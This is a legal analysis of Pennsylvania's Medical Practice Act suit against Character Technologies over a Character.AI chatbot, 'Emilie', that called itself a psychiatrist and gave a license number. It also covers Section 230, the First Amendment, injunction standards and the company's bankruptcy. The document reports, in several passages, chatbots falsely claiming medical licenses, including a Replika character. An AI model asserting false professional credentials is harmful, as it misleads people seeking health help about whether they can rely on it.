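Courts elsewhere may consider parts of the same theory first. In 2026, private plaintiffs sued OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, accusing it of giving medical advice without a license. ChatGPT normally answers as OpenAI's own product rather than as a user-created character, so its answers are easier to attribute to the company. But holding forth is harder to show unless the chatbot claimed to be a doctor, and ChatGPT did not claim to be licensed when White tested it in June. Without such a claim, the plaintiffs have to argue that the advice itself was medical practice, which is the weaker part of Pennsylvania's case. Unlike the Board, private plaintiffs also generally have to show that they were harmed.

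Florida's attorney general sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, under consumer protection law on June 1. According to McDermott, the state alleges that OpenAI promoted ChatGPT in a way that led people to think it could diagnose medical conditions. That claim concerns the company's own marketing, so Florida does not have to prove that a chatbot's words count as the company's own. A ruling for Florida would do little to settle whether a company can practice medicine through a chatbot.

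## What has the company answered, and how strong are its defences?

Character Technologies has responded to the suit in the press, but no court answer, or report of one, seems to have become public by early December 2026. The likely defenses described here are therefore ones that outside lawyers expect or that the company used in an earlier case. The three most important are that its characters are fiction and carry disclaimers, that Section 230 shields it from liability for other people's content, and that the First Amendment protects what the characters say.

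The argument about fiction fits this suit best, because the Board's case depends on whether someone presented themselves as a doctor, and the setting of the conversation is directly relevant to that. Section 230 is a weak defence against the Board's best evidence, the false license number, because no user wrote that number.

### What the company has said

On May 5, the day the suit became public, a company spokesperson told Bloomberg Government that the company does not comment on pending litigation. The spokesperson also said that the site's characters are "fictional and intended for entertainment and roleplaying", and that every chat carries "prominent disclaimers" that the character isn't real and that nobody should rely on it for "any type of professional advice". According to an Associated Press story in Newsday (2026), the company also said in its statement that everything a character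 says "should be treated as fiction".

In the remarks that reporters quoted, the company did not dispute any fact in the petition. It did not deny that the conversation took place or claim that the license number was genuine. It also did not mention the Medical Practice Act, Section 230 or the First Amendment.

The law firm Dechert (2026) attributes to the company the more developed argument that a user who knows an interaction is fictional cannot reasonably claim to have relied on it. Dechert cites no filing for this, and its lawyers may simply have inferred it from the spokesperson's remarks.

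A notice in the Pennsylvania Department of State's petition gave the company 30 days after service to file its defenses or objections. The company may have filed them without any reporter or law firm noticing, so the lack of coverage is only weak evidence that it did not respond.

Pennsylvania procedure affects which arguments the company could have made first. A defendant can file preliminary objections, which ask the court to dismiss a case before anyone has responded to the factual allegations. At that stage, judges generally assume the facts in the petition are true and consider only those facts. The petition does not mention disclaimers, so the company would have trouble relying on them then. Section 230 and the First Amendment are easier to raise, because the state's lawyers write in the petition that users create the characters and that a language model generates the conversation.

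### Fiction and disclaimers

Dechert describes an argument about reliance, a natural defense to a fraud claim. A person who sues for fraud normally has to show that they believed a false statement and lost something as a result. The Medical Practice Act doesn't require the Board to show either. The investigator presumably never thought he was talking to a psychiatrist, but that doesn't defeat the Board's claim.

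A stronger defence would be that the chatbot's statements were fiction, like those of an actor playing a doctor. A user who has read and understood that "Emilie" is not a real person also knows that she did not go to medical school and has no license. On this view, "I actually am licensed in PA" was a line of dialogue, and nobody held forth as a doctor.

The way Character.AI presents itself gives this argument some support. Derek Leben, who teaches ethics at Carnegie Mellon University, told the Associated Press that the site may raise different ethical questions from ChatGPT or Claude because it explicitly markets itself as a place for fiction and role-play. TechTarget's *Pennsylvania vs. Character.AI* (2026) quotes the company's website, which describes a mix of "storytelling, gaming, social connection, and creative expression". The company also displays its warnings more openly than some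 rival sites, which put theirs in the terms of service, according to Insurance Journal's *As Pennsylvania Cracks Down on AI, Multiple Chatbots Continue to Pose* (2026), a reprint of White's June story.

The company could also use the state's own proposals to argue that its notices already tell users what officials want them to know. In his budget address, Shapiro called for regular reminders that no human is on the other side of a chat, and the bill the state Senate passed in March would require frequent ones. When Shapiro announced the suit, he said that Pennsylvanians "deserve to know who — or what — they are interacting with online".

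The Board's best reply is that the character gave the investigator a specific assurance when he asked about a license, even though a general notice on the site said the character was not real. A worried patient is more likely to rely on a direct answer than on a standing notice.

Jennifer Kraschnewski, a physician who directs a research institute at Penn State, told Spotlight PA that she was not convinced disclaimers get through to users, who often take their symptoms to AI models much as they would to a search engine. This was her opinion as a clinician, not a test result. In a 2026 poll by KFF, a health research organization, about a third of adults said they had used AI chatbots for physical or mental health information in the past year, TechTarget reported. That figure is for chatbots in general and does not show how many people take health questions to role-play characters.

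Kraschnewski also co-wrote a study in which common language models gave a diagnosis that physicians considered accurate about 76% of the time. She says their error rate was more than double that of an average physician. This is a reason to worry about medical advice from chatbots, but it has little to do with holding forth, because a chatbot with perfect accuracy could still break § 422.10 by claiming a license.

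Neither § 422.10 nor § 422.38 mentions a reasonable user, so a court would have to decide how much the user's understanding matters. If the judges applied the words literally, a disclaimer would make no difference, and neither would the fact that a speaker was an actor on a stage. The judges would almost certainly want some way to exclude actors and novelists, and the idea of inviting public confidence, from the 1918 *Seibert* decision, would provide one. To decide whether "Emilie" invited confidence, they would have to consider what was on the screen, including any disclaimer.

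A federal judge in Florida has considered a related question in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, the suit by the mother whose teenage son died. The mother argued that the company had misled consumers, citing characters with labels such as "Psychologist" and "Therapist" and descriptions that claimed expertise in particular kinds of therapy. The law professor Eric Goldman, in *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, objected that this "sounds more like gameplay than the marketing of licensed services". But the only dismissal he reports is of a claim for intentional infliction of emotional distress, so the consumer protection claim apparently survived, which means only that the judge found it plausible enough to continue.

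Lawyers who have commented on the Pennsylvania case mostly warn companies against depending on disclaimers. Jordan Cohen, a health care partner at the law firm Akerman who is not involved in the case, told TechTarget that developers should "be careful about relying on disclaimers as a safe harbor". He recommended testing chatbots by trying to provoke bad answers. National Law Review's *When an AI Chatbot Calls Itself a Doctor* (2026) similarly suggests that disclaimers may not be enough for a product whose bots claim credentials and offer assessments to people who want health guidance. Both offer cautious advice to businesses, and neither cites a Pennsylvania decision on disclaimers.

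The company also had some warning that officials objected to this kind of conduct. In December 2025, the attorneys general of 39 states and the District of Columbia sent a letter about misleading chatbot messages to 13 technology firms, including Character Technologies. They wrote that "it is illegal to provide mental health advice without a license", according to Newsday. The letter does not bind a court, but it would make it harder for the company to argue that a disclaimer was all anyone could have expected of it.

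Replika, a rival company, was more conciliatory when Spotlight PA asked about its own characters. It said it "is not a medical triage service" but had "taken measures" to address "valid concerns" in the Pennsylvania suit.

The disclaimers on Character.AI are probably enough for a user who came to act out a story, but they are much less convincing for someone who has symptoms and asks whether the doctor is licensed. The petition does not show how many people of each kind chatted with "Emilie". If the case reached a hearing, the company would want evidence that most of them were role-playing, and the Board would want testimony from a user who came with real symptoms.

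### Section 230

The main provision of Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996 bars courts from treating the provider of an "interactive computer service" as "the publisher or speaker" of information that came from "another information content provider". This is why people defamed in a Facebook post usually have to sue whoever wrote it rather than Facebook. Section 230 also overrides inconsistent state laws, so the Board cannot avoid it merely by being a state agency.

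Cohen predicted that the company would use this defence. Character.AI is clearly an interactive computer service, and the Board treats the company as the speaker of what "Emilie" said, so the argument would be about who provided the words.

A recent case against TikTok shows why the Board can't easily avoid that question. Kentucky sued TikTok over the design and marketing of its app, and TikTok raised both Section 230 and the First Amendment in its motion to dismiss, according to the order published by the Kentucky Attorney General. The court let the suit go ahead, explaining that Kentucky's theory "does not depend upon the contents of any particular video or post", as quoted by Net Influencer. Pennsylvania's theory depends entirely on the contents of particular messages, so the Board has to show that the company provided at least some of them.

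The company's Section 230 defence is strongest for the character's description, because a user probably wrote it. If the Board had sued over the description alone, the case would resemble a suit against a dating site over a member's false claim to have a medical degree, and Section 230 would probably defeat it. The petition's complaint about "allowing" a character to pose as a doctor further weakens the Board's position, because Section 230 protects companies that allow other people's content to appear.

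The license number is different because it came from the company's model. Section 230 defines a content provider as anyone responsible "in whole or in part" for creating or developing information, so the company could lose its protection even if it was not the only author.

The company could still try to attribute the license number to other people. The user who set up "Emilie" asked for a doctor and the investigator asked for a license, so both contributed to the reply, but neither supplied the number or the claim that it was valid. The company could also argue that its model only repackages text that other people wrote. Leben told the Associated Press that AI companies increasingly defend themselves by saying they provide information available elsewhere on the internet. That is a reasonable description of a chatbot that summarizes a web page, but it is much less convincing when the chatbot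 makes up a credential.

Cohen also doubted that the defense would succeed. Developers can fine-tune a model (train it further for a particular purpose) and write standing instructions that limit its output. "So, it's not just a case of someone posting an article on a server", he told TechTarget. His general point about control applies strongly here because the company could presumably instruct its model never to give out a license number.

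It is unclear whether the company raised Section 230 as a defence in *Garcia*. All Global News' *Character AI First Amendment Claim*, a repost of another outlet's article, reports that the motion to dismiss did not address it. Other accounts differ, but Goldman's detailed discussion of the ruling does not mention Section 230 either. If the company left it out of a case with so much at stake, its lawyers may have doubted that it covers text generated by the company's own model.

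In Pennsylvania, Section 230 could still limit what the Board wins. A court might hold the company responsible for the model's claim to a license but not for the titles users put in their descriptions. The company would then have to control what its model generates, without having to check millions of user-written profiles for the word "doctor".

### *Garcia* and whether chatbot output is speech

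The First Amendment limits the power of government, including the states, to restrict speech. Character Technologies has already argued in *Garcia* that this protection covers conversations with characters.

Megan Garcia sued the company, its founders and Google in October 2024, after the death of her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer. According to her complaint, he killed himself moments after telling a character based on Daenerys Targaryen, from *Game of Thrones*, that he would "come home right now". The company compared the suit to earlier ones that blamed suicides on an Ozzy Osbourne song and on the game Dungeons & Dragons. Its lawyer Jonathan Blavin wrote in the motion to dismiss, as quoted by Courthouse News, "The medium makes no difference; the First Amendment bars such claims".

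Judge Anne Conway rejected most of the motion in May 2025. She wrote that the defendants "fail to articulate why words strung together by an LLM [large language model] are ..." (Brittain, 2025, *Court Says Google, AI Firm Must Face Mother's Lawsuit*). According to the Free Speech Center, she was "not prepared" to hold that the output was speech "at this stage". The company could therefore try again with a better argument. She also accepted that the company could assert its users' First Amendment right to receive speech.

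Goldman thought the passage about strung-together words was plainly wrong, because speech is words strung together. He thought the judge could reasonably have asked who was speaking. He also noted that a federal court in Illinois had rejected claims that the game Roblox was addictive, partly because the First Amendment protects engaging expression, and that Conway did not discuss that decision.

FIRE, a free speech organization, supported an early appeal. Its *Proposed Amicus Brief in Support of Appeal* (2025) describes AI as a pervasive tool for communicating and finding information. FIRE's case page, *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc*, calls the judge's treatment of the First Amendment "cursory".

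The parties agreed to settle in January 2026. The court dismissed the case and gave them 90 days to finalize the agreement or reopen the suit for good cause, according to JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026). The case therefore ended without a trial. Conway's remarks remain a federal trial judge's provisional view and do not bind the Commonwealth Court.

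That court should probably assume that the replies are speech. They are English sentences that people read for their meaning, and the Board objects to that meaning. It would be odd to hold that "I actually am licensed in PA" can break a law about claims without being speech. The Board does not need to win this point anyway. Mary Anne Franks, a law professor at George Washington University, notes in Bloomberg Law's *AI Chatbot Suits Open New Frontier in Debate Over Online Speech* that the Constitution does not automatically protect speech.

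### False claims and professional speech

The First Amendment can protect a lie. In *United States v. Alvarez* (2012), the U.S. Supreme Court struck down a federal law that made it a crime to lie about receiving a military medal. Xavier Alvarez, a member of a California water board, had falsely said at a public meeting that he held the Medal of Honor. The government pointed to old laws against fraud and defamation and asked for a broader power to punish false statements, but the Court refused. The lead opinion suggested that the government could publish a list of medal holders instead. Character Technologies could similarly argue that Pennsylvania already lets anyone look up a doctor's license.

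The Board would reply that its case is closer to fraud than to boasting, because "Emilie" claimed a license while discussing whether she could assess a patient for medication, whereas Alvarez was not offering anyone a service. The lead opinion in *Alvarez* also distinguished laws against impersonating government officials, which do more than restrict false speech. A false claim to hold a medical license similarly relies on the state's authority, since only the Board can issue a real one.

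However, the comparison with fraud is imperfect, because fraud generally requires a deliberate lie and a victim who relied on it. The Board doesn't have to show either under the Medical Practice Act, which makes its case easier to prove but harder to defend under the First Amendment.

The most important recent decision is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Chiles v. Salazar*, issued on March 31, 2026, a month before the Board sued. Kaley Chiles, a licensed counselor in Colorado who only talked with her clients, challenged a state ban on conversion therapy for minors, which covers attempts to change a young person's sexual orientation or gender identity. By eight votes to one, the Court held that the law, as applied to her, restricted speech based on viewpoint, because it let a counselor support a client's gender transition but not help a client who wanted to avoid one. The Court sent the case back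 because the lower courts had not reviewed the law strictly enough.

Both sides in the Pennsylvania case can draw on Justice Gorsuch's majority opinion in *Chiles*. It builds on *NIFLA v. Becerra* (2018), which concerned a California law that required crisis pregnancy clinics to make certain statements to clients. California had argued that professionals' speech deserves less protection than other people's. The Court rejected that idea in *NIFLA* and again in *Chiles*. Gorsuch also refused to let Colorado reclassify talk as conduct by calling it "treatment". A law that restricts speech because of its content normally has to pass strict scrutiny, which means the government must prove that the restriction is narrowly tailored to a compelling interest.

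These points would help the company if the Board tried to stop characters from discussing depression. Colorado's lawyers conceded that life coaches and others without a license could lawfully give the advice Chiles wanted to give. The company could argue that a fictional character should be at least as free to talk about sadness as a life coach. Any claim that the conversation itself was medical practice is therefore the weakest part of the Board's case.

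The claim about the license is much safer. In *Chiles*, Gorsuch distinguished Colorado's ban from traditional licensing laws, which set the qualifications a person needs to practice a profession. Section 422.10 is a licensing law of that kind and does not favor any view about psychiatry. A character can express any opinion about depression without claiming to hold a license.

The history of regulation also helps the Board. Gorsuch noted that the first state law licensing counselors apparently dated only from 1976, too late to show a long tradition of regulation. Pennsylvania's ban on holding oneself forth as a practitioner goes back at least to the 1911 law in *Seibert*.

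Justice Kagan, joined by Justice Sotomayor, wrote separately that a law that restricts speech by its content but not its viewpoint would raise "a different and more difficult question". They left that question for another case, but Kagan suggested that many such rules about health care may not need the strictest review, because they carry little risk that the government is suppressing ideas it dislikes. Justice Jackson, the lone dissenter, would have given states more room to regulate medical speech, so at least three justices appear open to a rule like Pennsylvania's.

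Commentators have read *Chiles* more broadly. Bloomberg Law's *Chiles Alters Trajectory for Professional Speech Cases* (2026) predicts that it could make it harder for states to defend medical practice laws against free speech challenges. NetChoice, a trade group for internet companies, calls the decision "a direct warning" to states that want to control how AI systems communicate. Its argument is mainly about new AI bills that require disclosures or forbid certain outputs, and is weaker against an old rule that applies equally to chatbot companies and individuals.

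A narrow order would have a reasonable chance of surviving even strict scrutiny. Protecting patients from fake doctors is a compelling interest by most standards, and the order could be limited to false claims of a current Pennsylvania license. An order against all doctor characters would be much harder to justify, because it would also stop people from writing hospital stories. The Board's request is too vague to show which order it wants.

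### Conflicts between the defenses

The company would have difficulty making all of these arguments at full strength. To use Section 230 as a defence, it has to argue that other people provided the characters' words, but its free speech claim is strongest if it says that the words, or the choices behind them, are its own.

In *Garcia*, the company avoided this conflict by relying on its users' right to receive speech. Goldman compared the tactic to writing in the passive voice, since the company never had to say who was speaking. He thought the company gave up some of its best arguments by doing this. The tactic would also be awkward in Pennsylvania, because few users have an interest in hearing a false answer to a sincere question about a license. Users who want to act out a scene in a clinic have a better claim, but only if the chat is fiction.

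The argument about fiction avoids the conflict because it doesn't depend on who wrote the words. It also lets judges respect the First Amendment without ruling on it, and courts often prefer to read a law in a way that avoids a constitutional problem. The Commonwealth Court could hold that a person "holds forth" as a doctor only when a reasonable listener would take the claim as real. The Board could still win under that reading, since the character gave its license number in answer to a direct question. But the Board would need evidence of what ordinary users of Character.AI see and understand, and the petition contains none.

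## What must the state show for a preliminary injunction, and what has the court done?

There appears to be no public report of a hearing, ruling or settlement in the Board's case by early December 2026, seven months after the filing. The court may still have issued routine orders that no journalist or law firm wrote about. There is also no report that the Board applied for the preliminary injunction that the governor's office announced in May.

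If the Board applies, it must meet six requirements. The hardest will probably be showing a clear right to relief, because no Pennsylvania court seems to have decided whether a company breaks the Medical Practice Act when its chatbot claims to be licensed.

### The docket so far

The case number is 220 MD 2026. "MD" stands for "miscellaneous docket", not "medical doctor". The miscellaneous docket is the court's list of cases that start in that court.

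| Date (2026) | Event |
|---|---|
| May 1 | The Board files the petition, and its lawyer certifies service on the company |
| May 5 | The governor's office announces the suit and says it is seeking a preliminary injunction |
| June 1 | Earliest likely deadline for the company's response |
| October 12 | The company files for bankruptcy in Delaware |
| October 14 | State attorneys general mention the suit in a notice to the bankruptcy court |

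Carolyn DeLaurentis, chief counsel at the Pennsylvania Department of State, certified that she served the company on May 1. She listed certified mail to its California office and its registered agent in Delaware, the firm that accepts legal papers for it, and personal service on the agent. If the agent received the papers that day, the 30 days to respond ended on Sunday, May 31, so the deadline would have moved to Monday. Lawyers often agree to extend such deadlines, so a response later in the summer would not have been unusual.

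The notice on the petition also warned that the court could enter judgment against the company if it failed to respond. No report suggests that the Board asked for a judgment on that ground. Bloomberg Government named lawyers for the state but none for the company, which is unsurprising because the story ran the day the suit became public.

The company does not seem to have tried to move the case to federal court, and it would have had little chance of succeeding. Federal courts can hear disputes between citizens of different states, but a state does not count as a citizen for this purpose. The Board's only claim is under state law, and a federal defense such as Section 230 does not by itself allow a defendant to move a case to federal court. The bankruptcy filing would not have helped much either, because the federal law that allows bankruptcy-related cases to be moved excludes suits that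 enforce a government's regulatory power.

The closest thing to settlement talks involved state attorneys general. In their October notice, they wrote that several states had investigated the company, partly over chatbots that posed as licensed professionals. The states had worked with the company on terms but "could not reach agreement" before it filed for bankruptcy, according to Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026). Pennsylvania's attorney general signed the notice, but the Board is a separate body, and Bot Mutiny's account does not indicate that it took part in the talks. The account mentions the Board's suit but gives no outcome.

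Law firms were also still describing the case as new and unresolved in late summer. Cooley's August notice, *AI Chatbot's Medical Claims Highlight Enforcement Risks* (2026), mentions the filing and the questions it raises about state licensing and federal oversight, but no ruling.

Seven months without a reported decision is not very long for this court. The Commonwealth Court of Pennsylvania's *Court Opinions and Postings* page listed 20 opinions for December 2 to 4, 2026. None was in the Board's case, and one was in a 2024 case from the same docket. A preliminary injunction is meant to move much faster, so the apparent lack of an application for one is more significant than the lack of a final ruling.

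### How the Board would apply

Rule 1532 of Pennsylvania's appellate rules lets the Commonwealth Court grant "special relief" while a case is under way. The Board would have to apply for it and explain why the court should act before deciding the case, which the petition alone does not do.

Under Pennsylvania's civil rules, a judge may rely on the facts in a petition and on written statements from witnesses when deciding whether to grant a preliminary injunction. A state agency doesn't have to post a bond, the money that a private plaintiff puts up to cover the defendant's losses if the injunction turns out to be a mistake.

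Under the same rules, if a preliminary injunction involves freedom of expression, the defendant can demand a final hearing. The court must hold the hearing within three days and file its decision within 24 hours of the hearing's end. If it misses either deadline, the injunction dissolves. The company would very likely argue that this provision applies to an order about what its characters may say, so the Board would be wise to have its full case ready before applying for an injunction, including the complete conversation with "Emilie" and a witness who could explain it.

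### The six requirements

The Pennsylvania Supreme Court listed the requirements in *Summit Towne Centre v. Shoe Show of Rocky Mount* (2003), a dispute between a shopping center and a shoe store. It repeated them in *Warehime v. Warehime* (2004), which concerned a family's fight for control of a food company. The side that wants the injunction has to show all of the following:

1. The injunction is necessary to prevent immediate and irreparable harm that money could not adequately compensate.
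2. Refusing the injunction would cause more harm than granting it, and granting it would not substantially harm other interested parties.
3. The injunction would restore the situation that existed just before the alleged wrongdoing.
4. The right to relief is clear, and the applicant is likely to win the case.
5. The injunction is reasonably suited to stopping the conduct.
6. The injunction would not harm the public interest.

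A judge can refuse an injunction if the applicant fails on any one of these.

### Irreparable harm without a victim

The first requirement looks difficult for the Board to meet, because it has not alleged that "Emilie" harmed anyone. Under Pennsylvania law, the Board can overcome this difficulty if the conduct breaks a statute.

In the leading case, *Pennsylvania Public Utility Commission v. Israel* (1947), the commission wanted to stop people from running taxis without the certificates that state law required. The Pennsylvania Supreme Court reasoned that when the legislature makes conduct unlawful, it has in effect decided that the conduct injures the public, so continuing it is an irreparable injury. The commission therefore did not have to show that any passenger had been harmed.

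The court applied the rule again in *SEIU Healthcare Pennsylvania v. Commonwealth* (2014). A union and others had tried to stop the state from closing public health centers that, they argued, a statute required it to keep open. The Commonwealth Court refused a preliminary injunction, and the Supreme Court reversed. The Commonwealth Court would also hear the Board's application, and after that reversal its judges are unlikely to overlook the rule.

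The Board's case resembles the taxi case, since both concern people or companies accused of doing licensed work without a license. The Medical Practice Act also helps the Board, because § 422.38 does not require the Board to show that anyone was injured.

But the rule in *Israel* helps the Board only if it can show that the company probably broke the law. A taxi driver who carries passengers without a certificate has plainly done so, whereas the main dispute here is over what the Medical Practice Act means. If the Board shows that it is likely to win, which is the fourth requirement, it has probably also met the first, irreparable harm.

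The rule also concerns ongoing conduct. The petition describes a single, undated conversation. The latest date in its account of the facts is April 17, when the state's lawyers recorded the number of interactions with "Emilie". By December, a judge would want more recent evidence that characters on the site still claim to hold Pennsylvania licenses. The Board could easily get it by having an investigator open another chat.

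The delay could count against the Board, because an applicant that waits seven months will have trouble explaining why it cannot wait for a final decision. The Board could reasonably reply that a breach of a licensing law harms the public every day it continues, but that argument would have been more convincing in May.

Evidence of actual harm could strengthen the Board's case, though the Board may not need it. According to a WNEP report listed by the Shapiro Administration, the bot gave out a real doctor's license number. If the Board could prove this, it would have a concrete example of harm that money would not easily repair, because the doctor would have no control over what the chatbot said under that number.

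### A clear right to relief

To meet the fourth requirement, the Board need only show that there are substantial legal questions to resolve, as the Supreme Court explained in *SEIU Healthcare*. It can do so with the character's false claim to a license, without proving its whole case in advance.

Judges look for more than a plausible argument, and they tend to be cautious about settling a new question early in a case. Randi Seigel, a partner at the law firm Manatt, told Law360 that the suit raised novel issues because the AI tool itself was not pretending to practice medicine. She said a user-generated character was offering itself as a health care provider, which raised the question of "how much the developer must police the use of its product".

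Seigel's description fits the words "Doctor of psychiatry", which a user probably wrote, much better than it fits the license number, which came from the company's model. If the Board based its application mainly on the number, it would avoid much of her objection, but it would still have to persuade the judge that the model's words count as the company's own.

The company would also argue that the court should not restrict speech before the case is over. In *Oberholzer v. Galapo* (2024), a dispute between neighbors over backyard signs, the Pennsylvania Supreme Court held that the state constitution barred an injunction against the signs. That case did not involve licensing, and the signs expressed opinions about racism and hatred, not a claim to a professional credential. Even so, the ruling would make a judge careful about the wording of any order against Character Technologies.

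The Board has a fair chance of meeting this requirement for false claims to a Pennsylvania license. Its chance is much lower for the broader argument that "Emilie" practiced medicine by mentioning depression and offering an assessment. *Goslin*, the midwife's case from 2008, makes that argument difficult, and a judge could stop the false license claims without ruling on it.

### The other four requirements

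The balance of harm favors the Board if the order is narrow. The company would lose very little if its characters could no longer tell people they hold real medical licenses. Its users would lose little too, since most role-play does not depend on a license number. A judge might weigh the harms differently if the company had to remove thousands of characters, because users would lose stories they had written and conversations they valued.

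To meet the third requirement, the order must restore an earlier situation, but the petition does not say when a user created "Emilie" or when characters on the site first claimed to be licensed. Pennsylvania courts usually look for the last lawful and uncontested situation, which here would be a site whose characters made no such claims. An order to stop making a particular false claim fits this fairly well. An order to redesign the site would require the company to do something new, and Pennsylvania courts are more reluctant to grant preliminary injunctions of that kind.

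Whether an injunction is suited to stopping the conduct depends on its wording and on whom it binds. The company's announcement, *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction*, names Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC as the winning bidder for the website, apps and AI models. The bidder is not a party to the Board's case. If the sale closed, an order against Character Technologies alone could fail to bind the business that runs the characters.

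The public interest is probably the easiest requirement for the Board to meet. In *Israel*, the taxi operators argued that their service benefited the public, but the court did not accept that breaking the law could be a public benefit. Character Technologies could make a stronger argument, because the public also has an interest in fiction and free speech. That argument would be hard to apply to a false license number given in a conversation about depression.

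### How a final injunction would differ

Under Section 422.38, courts "may" enjoin unlawful practice when the Board asks, but they must do so ("shall enjoin") only "if it is determined" that the respondent has engaged in it. The procedure is otherwise the same as in any other injunction suit.

A preliminary injunction comes before any such determination, so the mandatory wording doesn't apply and the judge must use the ordinary six-part test. The judge could find that the Board will probably win and still refuse the injunction, for example because the Board waited too long.

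If the court made a final ruling that the company practiced unlawfully, it would have to issue an injunction, even if the judges thought a stronger disclaimer was enough. They would still have to decide what the injunction covered, since the Act does not explain how to stop a chatbot from practicing medicine. The Pennsylvania Supreme Court explained in *Buffalo Township v. Jones* (2002) that a party seeking a permanent injunction, unlike one seeking a preliminary injunction, does not have to show irreparable harm or a need for immediate relief.

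The Board may be able to get a final ruling faster. Rule 1532 also allows "summary relief", which means judgment without a trial when the applicant's right is clear and the important facts are not in dispute. The company has not publicly denied that the conversation took place. If both sides accepted the transcript, the judges could decide as a question of law whether the Act covers the conversation. But the company would probably argue that what users see on the screen and how they understand it also matter, and a dispute over those facts could defeat the application.

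Either side could immediately appeal a ruling on a preliminary injunction. The appeal would go directly to the Pennsylvania Supreme Court because the case began in the Commonwealth Court. The justices would ask whether the judge had reasonable grounds for the decision, not whether they would have granted the injunction themselves, so the first ruling would be very important. An appeal from the final judgment would also go to the Supreme Court, which would decide for itself what the Act means.

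### How far an order could reach

An order that copied the petition's wording would do little more than tell the company to obey the Act. A court can punish a company for contempt only if the order made clear what the company had to do, so a judge would probably insist on more specific terms. The order's effect would depend heavily on its wording, as three possible versions show.

| Characters covered | What the company would have to find | Fiction affected | Fit with the Act |
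|---|---|---|---|
| "Emilie" alone | One character's page | Almost none | Matches the evidence but leaves the same conduct possible elsewhere |
| Any character that claims a Pennsylvania medical license | Claims in the replies, as the model writes them | A few lines of dialogue | Close to the ban on holding forth as authorized to practice |
| Any character presented as a health professional | Titles in names and descriptions, and roles that characters take on during a chat | Most medical fiction on the site | Poor, because it includes professions outside the Board's authority |

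**An order against "Emilie" alone** would be easy to obey, because the company could delete the character in minutes without examining any of the other 18 million or so. But the order would probably fail the fifth requirement, because the same model could make the same claim through another character. The investigator's search had already turned up many other characters, and any user could create a new doctor of psychiatry the same day.

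To comply with **an order against claims to a Pennsylvania license**, the company would have to check replies before users saw them, or train and instruct the model not to make such claims. Searching 18 million character descriptions would help little, because "Emilie" made the claim only in a reply. The number of characters would matter less than it first appears, because a change to the model could apply to all of them at once.

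ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini did not claim to be licensed in White's tests, which is some evidence that developers can prevent such claims. But those three are general assistants, and it may be harder to stop a model from claiming a license when it is designed to stay in character. The Replika character gave a license number only after White told it that it was a doctor, so a filter that checked only the character's description or the start of the chat would have missed the claim.

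Some claims would also be hard to classify. A character might say that it sees patients at a Philadelphia hospital every Tuesday, which implies a Pennsylvania license without mentioning one. A user writing a courtroom drama might want a surgeon to testify that she is licensed in the state. The court could handle most cases like the drama by forbidding a character to assure the user that its own license is real while allowing scenes about other people's licenses, though no filter would apply that rule perfectly.

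This order fits the Act best. A claim to hold a license is direct evidence of holding forth as authorized to practice, and the Board grants that authority. The order would not cover everything § 422.10 forbids, because a character could still call itself a physician without mentioning a license. It also would not cover "Emilie's" claim to be registered in the UK. The company could limit the change to users in Pennsylvania if it could tell where they were, but it might find it simpler to apply it everywhere.

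**An order against every character presented as a health professional** would be much harder to carry out. A search for the word "doctor" would find both Dr. Watson, the physician in the Sherlock Holmes stories, and the time traveler in *Doctor Who*, who isn't a physician. A model could classify the descriptions more accurately, but if it wrongly flagged only 1% of 18 million characters, the company would have about 180,000 mistakes to sort out. It would also miss characters that started presenting themselves as doctors only during a chat.

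The range of characters on the site adds to the problem. *AG Campbell Seeks Consumer Protections In Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026), from the Massachusetts Attorney General's Office, mentions fictional and celebrity personas and children's cartoon characters, as well as characters that could present themselves as psychologists, therapists and doctors. These groups could overlap, for example in a cartoon nurse.

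Some legal commentary, including National Law Review's *‘Emilie’ Is Not a Psychiatrist* (2026), makes the Board's request sound like this third version. The Act would not support an order that broad. Section 422.38 covers some work other than medicine, but only work that requires a license, certificate or registration from the Board.

The attorneys general asked for something closer to the third version in the bankruptcy case. Bot Mutiny reports that they want any buyer of the platform to remove characters that hold themselves out as therapists, doctors or attorneys. Their wording is somewhat narrower than a ban on all fictional health professionals, because a character in a hospital story does not necessarily hold itself out to the user as a real doctor. A buyer could agree to such a condition voluntarily, whereas the Board would have to show a judge that the Medical Practice Act required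 it.

A court would be most likely to grant the second version at the preliminary stage. If the Board wanted more, such as a ban on titles like "Doctor of psychiatry" when users come with real symptoms, it would do better to ask for it at the end of the case. By then it could have produced evidence of how people on Character.AI understand those titles.

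## What did the company's bankruptcy and sale do to the case?

The bankruptcy of Character Technologies probably did not stop the Board's suit, because federal law lets states keep enforcing health and safety laws against bankrupt companies. The sale of Character.AI is a bigger problem for the Board. If the sale closes, the Board will be suing a company that no longer runs any characters, and the business that runs them will not be a party to the suit. No court is known to have ruled on either point.

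### The filing and its causes

The company filed for Chapter 11 in the federal bankruptcy court in Delaware (No. 26-11603). Chapter 11 lets a company keep running its business while it reorganizes its debts or, as in this case, looks for buyers. The judge is Brendan Shannon, according to Jones (2026), *Character.AI’s December Bankruptcy Sale is Too Soon to Protect Kids’ Data*.

The company's chief executive blamed the bankruptcy on "significant legal, regulatory and operational headwinds", according to CBS News' *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes*. Law360's *Character.AI Files Ch. 11 With $20M Sale Bid From Disney* reported debts of more than $50 million and mentioned high development costs. The Board's suit was part of the regulatory pressure, but it sought no money, so it could have added little to the debts beyond legal fees.

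Disney made the opening bid, offering $20 million for a permanent, non-exclusive license to some of the company's technology, but not for the app. For the first month, the company had no publicly known buyer for the platform and might have had to shut it down, which would have taken "Emilie" offline without any ruling on the Medical Practice Act.

### Does the automatic stay cover the Board's suit?

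When a company files for bankruptcy, § 362(a) of the Bankruptcy Code immediately halts most lawsuits against it, without a judge's order. This automatic stay brings the company's creditors into one court and prevents the fastest of them from taking everything. It applies to suits that began before the bankruptcy, so the Board's suit had to stop on October 12 unless an exception applied.

The police power exception, § 362(b)(4), very probably does. The Board can rely on it if its suit meets these conditions:

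1. **A "governmental unit" brought the suit.** The Code's definition includes state agencies, and the Board is part of the Department of State.
2. **The suit enforces the government's "police and regulatory power".** Courts mainly ask whether the government is protecting the public or its own finances. Medical licensing is one of the oldest examples of this power. The U.S. Supreme Court upheld West Virginia's licensing law for doctors on that ground in *Dent v. West Virginia* (1889).
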